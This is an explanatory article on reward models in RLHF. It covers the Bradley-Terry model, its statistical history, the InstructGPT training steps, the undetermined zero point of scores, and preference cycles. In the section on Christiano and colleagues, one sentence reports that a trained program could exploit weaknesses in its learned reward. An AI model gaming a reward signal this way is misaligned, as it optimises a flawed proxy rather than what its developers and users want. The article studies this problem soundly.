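# Reward models as approximations of human preference: what a single score can and cannot capture

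## Background: how human comparisons become a training signal

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit the network to human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use it to train a language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

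A user sends a language model some text, called a prompt, and the model returns an answer. The model writes the answer one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so every possible answer has some probability of appearing. When researchers treat the model in training as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, they call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards).

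Take a user who writes "I think antibiotics shorten a cold, right?" Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the user is mistaken. A policy might give any of these answers:

| Answer | Content | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct: antibiotics do not shorten a cold | Short and plain |
| B | Correct: the same point | Long and hedged |
| C | Wrong: antibiotics do shorten a cold | Confident, agrees with the user |

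To make some of these more probable than others, training needs a signal that tells them apart.

### Why raters compare answers

People can supply that signal by writing good answers for the policy to imitate, and developers do use such demonstrations. But telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Similarly, someone who couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognise one.

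Raters could also grade each answer on a scale, say from 1 to 10, but these scores are hard to compare. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, noted that some members of a tasting panel use the whole scale while others use only part of it, and that their average scores differ. Bradley also quoted two food researchers who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide difference in average score between two samples shrank when they served a third, better sample alongside. Two raters who think equally well of answer B may therefore give it a 7 and a 5, and either score may change when answer A is shown next to it.

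A comparison needs no scoring scale, since the rater says only which of two answers is better, but it hides how large the difference was. Bradley conceded this, but added that where differences are small, a scoring scale can suggest more precision than the judgements have. Some developers ask for a graded comparison as a compromise. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. According to Lambert, the developers still reduced each reply to a binary choice before fitting the reward model, so a strong preference for A and a very slight one were recorded identically.

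A single comparison doesn't show how much better one option is than another, but repeating it with many raters recovers some of that information. If nine in ten raters choose A over C, and only six in ten choose A over B, then C is presumably further below A than B is. The statistics of paired comparison grew out of this idea of estimating the distance between options from how often raters choose one over the other.

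### From handwriting and chess to language models

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out how to infer a scale from comparisons. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* uses examples such as handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Each specimen gives the observer an impression of its excellence, which fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time. The more consistently one specimen wins, the further apart the two must lie on a scale of typical impressions. Thurstone called this scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not think it already existed in the mind. He thought it was safe to extend the method from one observer to a group as long as prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen did not split the group.

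The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached a similar method from chess at almost the same time, in a paper that some sources date to 1928 and others to 1929. He wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. He gave each player a strength, and set a player's chance of beating an opponent equal to the player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes the paper as isolated and far ahead of its time, and suggests that the researchers of the 1950s may never have seen it. Today's Elo chess ratings are based on the same model.

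The model is nonetheless named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who arrived at it independently in 1952 while working on taste tests. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) retells one of their examples, in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs fed three different diets. Each judge made fifteen comparisons. The first chose diet one only once and the other two diets seven times each. The second chose diet one seven times, diet two five times and diet three three times. The pooled totals were 8, 12 and 10, and a statistical test on them found no clear difference between the diets. The judges did have preferences, but they disagreed, and pooling their choices hid the disagreement.

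In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce grounded the Bradley-Terry model in a general principle of choice. Under Luce's choice axiom, the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If raters pick A three times as often as C, they should keep doing so when B is added. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows how the axiom leads to Zermelo's formula. If the axiom holds, each option can be given a positive number such that the chance of choosing it is its number divided by the sum of the numbers for all available options. With two options, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

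*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach into modern machine learning by replacing the list of strengths with a neural network, which can also score items that no one has compared. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. They fitted a network to people's choices and trained the program to earn a high score from it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers found that comparisons were easier for people than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. They also reported that the program could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward, and that gathering fresh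 comparisons during training helped to prevent this.

### The three steps of RLHF

Later researchers applied the method to text, first to tasks such as summarising. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it to the broad mix of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts, then applied RLHF to the resulting model.

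The first step is to collect comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at once, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

In the second step, the developers build the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model and replaced its final layer, which produces word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the network until the answers that raters preferred tended to score above the ones they rejected. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the difference between two scores to the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other.

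In the third step, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts in this step, with no human labels. Using the reward model in place of raters makes the method affordable, but it also means that nobody checks the individual scores.

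Developers do not let the policy chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and measure the drift by a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the policy writes, they compare its probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and an answer that has become ten times as probable contributes about 2.3. The policy then maximises

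average score − (1/k) × KL divergence

where k is the optimisation pressure. A large k makes drift cheap and lets the policy go far in pursuit of score, while a small k holds it near its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty, whose weight 1/k it writes as β. The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason matters more for interpreting a score. Raters compared answers written by the starting model or one close to it, so if the policy drifts into a style they never saw, its score there is an extrapolation.

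The procedure worked very well as judged by the raters, who preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which uses the same comparisons to adjust the policy itself, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this method needs no separate reward model because the best policy under the drift penalty already encodes the scores. The more that policy's probability for an answer exceeds the starting model's, the higher that answer's score.

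### Preference-trained reward models in 2026

In 2022 the preference score was the main signal in this kind of training, but by 2026 it is one of several. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert divides training tasks by whether they have a right answer. For those that do, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass a test, developers can use a verifiable reward, which is computed by checking the answer. They use preferences for tasks without a right answer, such as deciding which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

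A language model can now replace the human rater, sometimes with a rubric (a written list of criteria) as its only human guidance. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use no human data and rely instead on AI feedback or on reward models that others have built. Cost is one reason, since a contract of about $500,000 for human comparisons is considered small. The leading developers have not disclosed how they balance human and AI judgements in their latest models.

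The two kinds of task overlap. Developers sometimes build preference pairs from checks, using a correct solution to a mathematics problem as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Many questions in ordinary conversation also have a right answer but no check attached. The antibiotics question, for example, has a correct answer that no unit test can verify, and the user also cares whether the reply is clear and civil. Unless someone has prepared a reference answer, a preference judgement has to cover correctness, clarity and civility together.

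### Correctness, preference and score

An answer's correctness, a rater's preference and a reward model's score are easy to confuse. An answer is correct if it is true or solves the task, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A rater's preference is the answer that one person chose from a particular pair under particular instructions. The score is the output of a network fitted to many such choices.

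The preferred answer in a comparison is often only the better of the two shown, as Lambert notes, and both may be wrong. Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore reverse a choice between two answers even though the facts were the same. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

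The score can also differ from the rater's preference. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and tested reward models on the choices of a group left out of the training data. The models predicted about 70% of these choices, compared with about 72% for raters whose choices were in the training data. In more than a quarter of pairs, then, the models gave a higher score to the answer the rater had rejected. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the raters, which no single score for each answer could reproduce.

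A can be correct while a rater who shares the user's belief about antibiotics prefers C and the reward model scores B highest because raters elsewhere tended to choose long answers. Of these three judgments, only the reward model's score is used to train the policy.

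## What a Bradley-Terry score means

Raters supply only choices, and a reward model returns numbers such as 0.6 or −3. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. This is Zermelo's formula for chess players in another notation. Each score is the natural logarithm of a strength, so a ratio of strengths becomes a difference of scores.

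### Where the formula comes from

The derivation starts from Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. Treat the impression an answer makes as its score plus random noise. A rater then prefers A to B when

r(A) + noise on A > r(B) + noise on B

How often this happens depends on the difference between the scores and on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The difference between two Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so in his model the probability of choosing A follows the cumulative Gaussian curve.

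The Bradley-Terry model follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. A Gumbel variable is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), so the impression of an answer with score r is below x with probability exp(−s·e^(−x)), where s = e^r is the answer's strength. The probability that A wins is the probability density of A's impression at x times the chance that B's impression is below x, integrated over all x. This integral equals s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), which is σ(r(A) − r(B)).

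Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological motivation for each kind of noise. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it tends towards a Gaussian distribution, and if it is the strongest of them, it usually tends towards a Gumbel. It is hard to say which is closer to what happens when a rater reads two answers, but the two fitted models are usually very similar.

The noise can also come from different sources. Thurstone considered one observer whose impressions vary between occasions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead gives each rater a fixed bias towards each answer, so the randomness comes from which rater does the comparison. Both accounts lead to the same formula, so a 60% preference for A produces the same scores whether every rater wavers or 60% of raters firmly prefer A. Both accounts also assume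 that each answer has one true utility, which raters perceive with error.

### Fitting the scores

To fit a reward model, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the raters' choices. For one comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made.

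| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

Training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons, which maximizes the probability the model assigns to the recorded choices. Each comparison raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one, in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of that choice. A choice the model already predicts with 98% probability therefore changes the scores little, while a confident mistake changes them a lot.

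This procedure is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of features such as its length and its number of hedging phrases. The difference between two answers' scores is then a weighted sum of the differences in those features, with the same weights, so the weights can be fitted by logistic regression on those differences. A reward model works the same way, except that a language model computes the features and training adjusts them as well as the weights.

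Chess players and language models on a public leaderboard compete many times, so each one's score can be estimated separately. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately. The reward model has to infer the score from the answer's resemblance to other answers.

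*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that an item that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit. If each answer is compared only once, this is true of every preferred answer. A reward model avoids infinite scores only because it scores all answers with the same weights, or because developers penalise extreme values.

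### A worked example

Suppose that many raters compare the three answers to the antibiotics question, and that 55% prefer the long correct answer B to the short correct answer A, while 60% prefer A to the wrong answer C. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and under the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference between two scores:

- B over A: log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20
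- A over C: log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

B's score must therefore be 0.61 higher than C's, and σ(0.61) is 65%. The model has to predict that 65% of raters prefer B to C, even if no rater has compared them. Multiplying the odds gives the same result. The odds are 11 to 9 for B over A and 3 to 2 for A over C, so they are 11 to 6 for B over C. Hamilton and colleagues trace this multiplication rule to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and show that it is enough to derive the whole model.

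Real raters may not follow the rule: they might prefer B to C 80% of the time, or only half the time. With three answers, the model has two adjustable gaps to describe three percentages. With ten answers, it has nine gaps to describe 45 percentages, as a formula from Fang and colleagues implies. The model can fit the percentages exactly only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero, a condition that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses as a test.

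The percentages determine only the differences between scores. C, A and B could score 0, 0.41 and 0.61, or 5, 5.41 and 5.61. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences, so it doesn't change any prediction or the training loss.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

A score therefore has no natural zero, so its sign does not indicate whether an answer is good or bad.

Comparisons within prompts also leave score differences between prompts undetermined. Suppose a reward model gives 2.1 to an answer about antibiotics and 0.4 to a poem that another user asked for. Raters compared answers about antibiotics with each other and poems with each other, so adding 10 to every poem's score would fit their choices equally well. According to Fang and colleagues, comparisons fix a set of scores up to a single constant only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. No chain connects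 the answers to these two prompts, so each prompt has its own constant. The difference between 2.1 and 0.4 therefore reflects the network's design and training history, not any rater's comparison of the two.

A Bradley-Terry model depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes none of its predictions. This constant does no harm when the policy's training compares answers to the same prompt, because it cancels out. It does matter if a developer applies one cutoff to every prompt, for instance by discarding all answers that score below 1.

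Bradley-Terry scores are measured in units of the raters' noise. If raters became half as noisy while the answers stayed the same, the gap between A and C would double from 0.41 to 0.81, and the share preferring A would rise from 60% to 69%. A large gap can therefore mean that one answer is much better, or that it is slightly better and raters rarely miss the difference.

A score is also not a probability of being correct. Passing B's score of 0.61 through the logistic function gives 65%, which is only the chance that B beats an answer with a score of 0, such as C. Adding 5 to every score raises the result to 99.6%, although B itself hasn't changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 guide to fast decision-making models, recommends a separate calibration step for uses that need real confidence, such as blocking unsafe answers. Calibrating a score to give a probability of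 correctness requires examples that someone has marked as right or wrong.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies the related problem that Bradley-Terry scores provide no trusted threshold for accepting an answer. Its proposed reward model instead assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. An optional training step anchors the scale with labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which add the information about absolute quality that comparisons lack.

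### When different rewards produce the same choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what comparisons leave undetermined in multi-step tasks, such as controlling a robot. Each step earns a reward, and raters compare sequences of steps by their total reward, with later steps usually counting for less. The paper identifies which reward functions would lead to identical choices, given unlimited comparisons and logistic noise.

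The result depends on what raters can compare. If they can compare any fragments, including a single step against an empty sequence, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The empty sequence has zero reward by definition, so it sets the zero point that is missing when raters compare answers.

If raters see only complete sequences, moving reward between steps need not change any choice. For example, adding a bonus for reaching a halfway point and subtracting it on leaving, with an adjustment for the lower weight of later steps, keeps the totals the same. Adding the same constant to every total also leaves the choices unchanged. Similarly, if each sentence of a text counts as a step, a preference for one whole answer over another does not determine which sentence accounts for the difference.

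Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons can provide more information than perfect ones. If raters always chose the option with the higher total reward, their choices would be the same whether the gap was 0.1 or 10. With logistic noise, raters disagree often when the gap is small and rarely when it is large, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they choose each option. This works only if the noise has the assumed form, and the researchers point out that many other kinds of noise would not allow this inference. The size of a Bradley-Terry gap therefore depends on an assumption about how people make errors.

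### When the model fits, and what it learns when it does not

The derivation from noisy impressions begins by assuming that true scores exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons and ask when any set of scores could reproduce them. Their condition is that each answer must have a positive number h such that, for every pair that raters compare,

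(how often B beats A) / (how often A beats B) = h(B) / h(A)

The score is then the logarithm of h. In the worked example, h could be 11/6 for B, 3/2 for A and 1 for C.

One way to guarantee this condition is to choose the preferred and rejected answers independently. Imagine two pools of answers to the antibiotics question. Of every 26 answers in the preferred pool, 11 are like B, 9 like A and 6 like C, while the rejected pool has equal numbers of each. A developer builds comparisons by drawing one answer from each pool and ignores draws that pair an answer with itself. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the following score then fits exactly:

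score = log(share of the preferred pool / share of the rejected pool)

This gives 0.24 for B, 0.04 for A and −0.37 for C. The gaps are still 0.20 and 0.41. An answer scores above zero if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones.

Developers can create such data by having one language model write all the preferred answers and a weaker one write all the rejected answers. The score then measures how much more likely the stronger model was than the weaker one to write a given answer. Any difference in style between the two models will affect the score, whether or not it makes an answer better.

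With ordinary comparisons, an answer's ratio of wins to losses is not generally its score, because an answer may win often by meeting weak rivals. Bradley-Terry scores can also fit preferences when the preferred and rejected answers were not drawn independently. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever the scores reproduce the preferences, some pair of independent pools would produce the same preferences, even if the real data arose differently. They warn that the model may not suit data in which someone made each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then strongly dependent. Given their theorem, though, this dependence is a reason to check the model's fit but does not prove that the fit is poor.

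When no scores fit the real choice probabilities exactly, training finds the nearest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the real and predicted probabilities. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this average.

Suppose we change the example so that raters still prefer B to A 55% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but split evenly between B and C. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A and B the same score and predicts that each beats C 55% of the time. Each prediction is off by five percentage points, because the model predicts 50% for B over A, where the raters' figure is 55%, 55% for A over C, where it is 60%, and 55% for B over C, where it is 50%. If the B–C pair appears a hundred times as often as the others, the best fit puts B and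 C almost level and A above both, although raters prefer B to A 55% of the time. The ranking changed because the developers collected a different mix of pairs, while the raters' preferences stayed the same.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with known preferences. They trained one set of models on preferences that followed Bradley-Terry and another on preferences altered to violate it while keeping the same nearest Bradley-Terry model. With about 131,000 comparisons, both sets came close to the expected scores. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but remained at 6.6 points for the second. More data helps to find the nearest Bradley-Terry model, but it cannot remove the mismatch between that model and the actual preferences.

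The comparisons developers collect also matter when the Bradley-Terry model fits. Pukdee and colleagues identify two influences on how well a reward model orders new answers: the size of the score gaps in the training comparisons, and how well those comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs of answers from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They used another reward model to label which answer in each test pair was better. The model trained on UltraFeedback matched these labels on 82% of pairs, compared with 78% for the model trained on SHP and 74% and 75% for models trained on two datasets centred on safety. The safety datasets had larger gaps than SHP but covered the test differences less well.

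### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to help find good ones. On this view, it does not need accurate choice probabilities, and scores of 0, 1 and 2 would work as well as 0, 0.41 and 0.61.

A simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry training splits each comparison into two separate examples, one answer labelled as a winner and the other as a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label, and its log-odds serve as the score. The classifier in effect estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent, which is close to the Borda count used in voting theory.

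The researchers compared the methods in more than 12,000 set-ups. They used three open language models, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and two Anthropic datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They varied the number of comparisons, the rate of labelling errors and how they chose pairs. They used an existing reward model in place of the raters and added errors to its labels, more often when two answers had similar scores. To test each new reward model, they generated 500 answers per prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and checked how highly the existing reward model scored that answer.

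The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as labelling errors increased. InstructGPT's contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the conditions with more errors may be closer to ordinary practice, though disagreement between people is not the same as error.

Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, because such pairs are hard to label correctly. In a further test, the researchers scored ten answers per prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons helped greatly when the two middle answers were paired, and much less when the best was paired with the worst. These comparisons could also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. However, a person asked to compare an answer about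 antibiotics with a poem may not know what the question means, even though a simulated rater can easily make the comparison.

The experiments support the argument about order only for the selection method they tested, best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the selected answer the same.

RLHF with a drift penalty does use the gaps. If the policy can represent any distribution, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

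new odds of B over C = old odds × e^(k × (r(B) − r(C)))

where k is the optimisation pressure. With k = 1 and a gap of 0.61, the odds of producing B instead of C rise by a factor of 11/6, which is exactly the raters' odds of preferring B. With k = 5 they rise about 21-fold. If another reward model gave the same order but twice the gap, they would rise about 430-fold. A developer could undo a uniform doubling of all scores by halving k, but no choice of k can undo a distortion that stretches some gaps more than others.

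The gaps between scores also matter because a policy produces answers at random, so training depends on average scores. If B scores 0.61, A scores 0.41 and C scores 0, always giving A is better than an even mixture of B and C, which averages 0.30. If B's score rises to 3, the order stays the same, but the mixture averages 1.5 and is now better than A. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that order alone is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random.

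Some training algorithms rescale the scores but still depend on the gaps between them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the scores' overall scale and any constant added to all of them for that prompt. In a group containing A, B and C with their original scores, A is slightly above average, so training makes it more likely. If B's score rises to 3, A falls below average and training makes it less likely, although it still ranks second. *GOPO* (2026) argues that comparisons train a reward model to get the order right, while GRPO relies on the sizes of its scores. It proposes training the policy on ranks instead.

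Ranking the answers to each prompt is not enough to decide trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one version of a policy gives better medical answers and another writes better poems. Choosing between them requires knowing how much each improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only records of which answer was better can always select the most preferred version. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses voting theory to show that, even with better data collection, training on such records can fail to improve a model or can make it considerably worse.

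A Bradley-Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how consistently raters prefer it. If 95% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the score gap is 2.94. If 60% prefer an answer without a false medical claim to one that contains it, the gap is 0.41, so the spelling mistake affects the score about seven times as much as the false medical claim.

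## Preferences that no single scale can represent

A reward model scores all the answers to a prompt on a single scale. Some preferences follow patterns that no set of scores on that scale can represent.

### Transitivity and majority cycles

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Because raters' choices vary, statisticians state the condition in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if at least half of raters prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C, then at least half prefer A to C. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the last share to be at least as large as each of the other two. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because the first two shares determine the third. In the worked example, 55% of raters preferred B to A and 60% preferred A to C, so strong transitivity requires at least 60%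 to prefer B to C, while Bradley-Terry requires about 65%.

A majority cycle breaks even the weak condition. It is a loop of answers in which most raters prefer each answer to the next, and the last to the first. Voting theorists call it a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Three raters are enough to produce one with the answers to the antibiotics question:

| Rater | Order | Reason |
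|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Wants a correct answer, preferably a short one |
| 2 | B, C, A | Wants a full explanation and finds A curt |
| 3 | C, A, B | Shares the user's belief and dislikes long answers |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer answer A to answer B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of the three raters ranks the answers consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

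A Bradley-Terry model could reproduce these results only if A scored log(2) ≈ 0.69 above B, B scored 0.69 above C, and C scored 0.69 above A, which is impossible. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if the raters had chosen at random.

If developers never compare C with A, the model fits the two remaining pairs perfectly. It then scores A 1.39 higher than C and predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, although two-thirds actually prefer C.

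### The cycle test

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. If scores exist, the sum around a loop of three is

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For the converse, give one answer a score of 0 and find every other score by adding up log-odds along a chain of comparisons. Two chains to the same answer could disagree only if going out along one and back along the other made a loop with a nonzero sum. In the three-rater example the sum is 2.08, so no scores fit.

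Preferences can also fail this test without a majority cycle. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer B to A, 60% prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C. The order B, A, C agrees with every majority, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.20 + 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.78 instead of zero, so no Bradley-Terry scores fit these percentages exactly.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) define a reward model as capturing the preferences if the answer in each pair that most raters prefer has the higher score. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't have to reflect the percentage of raters who prefer that answer. They prove that, if there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no majority cycle.

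Checking the answers three at a time is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If most also prefer A to C, then A, C and D form a cycle. If most instead prefer C to A, then A, B and C form one.

### Why theory predicts so many cycles

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of answers grows. If three raters each rank the answers at random, with every order equally likely, any given three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. The proof divides n answers into separate groups of three, so the chance that no group forms a cycle is about (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 44% with 30 answers and 99.7% with 300. A similar result holds for larger panels.

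Real raters agree that some answers are better than others. The theorem extends to the Luce model of rankings, which allows for this agreement. In the model, each answer has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with probability proportional to weight among those that remain, so answers with large weights tend to rank high. The theorem requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, however many answers there are.

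This version still guarantees that a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of answers grows, but its explicit bound is weak. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only when there are about 29,000 answers for three raters, or about 17 million for five. The true probability may be much higher.

The assumption about rankings also limits what we can conclude about people from the theorem. In the Luce model, the chance that a rater places one answer above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so Bradley-Terry scores fit the whole population of such raters exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel ranks more and more answers, many with nearly equal weights, so many of the panel's majorities arise by chance. If the answers stay fixed and have different weights, a large enough panel will almost never produce a cycle.

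The theorem therefore shows that a small panel's majority preferences rarely fit on a single scale, but it does not show that people's underlying preferences are cyclic. Lasting disagreements like those among the three raters above would produce cycles that a larger panel could not remove, but how common such disagreements are is an empirical question. When Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible orders of three answers at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. Real populations are not random draws, so their rate may differ.

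### Cycles in human votes

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* looks for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. The analysis excludes ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then keeps the largest connected group of models. This leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

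The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part accounts for 4.2% of the total squared size. Sampling noise would produce some of this even if Bradley-Terry held exactly. In 2,000 sets of votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was rarely as large as the observed share (p = 0.008).

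The votes therefore depart slightly from Bradley-Terry. After correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, roughly the loss from predicting 50% when the true figure is 52%. In the three-rater cycle, the loss is 0.08 bits, about 60 times as large. A cyclic part as small as the one in these votes need not produce any majority cycle.

The result holds whether the minimum is 50 or 200 votes per pair, but counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens it to p = 0.06. The estimated excess is largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, but each category has too few votes to be sure of the difference. The paper's proposed explanation is that raters pay more attention to some differences than to others, though the votes do not establish this.

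This analysis compares whole models rather than answers to one prompt, and each percentage averages over many prompts and voters. Averaging can create a cycle among models if their ranking rotates between coding, poetry and medical prompts, as it did between the three raters. It can also hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt. Researchers cannot detect these hidden cycles in typical reward-model datasets, because doing so would require many raters to compare every pair of the same few answers.

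Language models that stand in for raters can produce cycles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles can come from a mixture of individually consistent orderings. Its statistical model recovers the separate orderings from the pooled choices.

Current evidence suggests that cycles are a minor source of error in reward models. InstructGPT's reward models scored the rejected answer higher in more than a quarter of pairs, and a misfit of about two percentage points from cycles would explain very little of that error. Cycles could matter more on questions where stable groups of raters rank the answers differently, because the mix of pairs collected could then determine the model's ranking.

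### When another answer changes the choice

Scores can also misrepresent preferences when more than two answers are available. Under Luce's choice axiom, also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the relative odds of choosing A over C do not depend on the other options. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" to show why the axiom fails when some options are near-duplicates.

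If people split evenly between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" should leave "dog" at one half, because the people who favour cats now divide their choices between two words. This changes the odds of "dog" against "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1, which Luce's choice axiom forbids. If every pair splits evenly, a reward model gives all three words the same score and predicts that each gets a third of the choices. This mistake does not show up in pairwise data, since 50% is correct for every pair.

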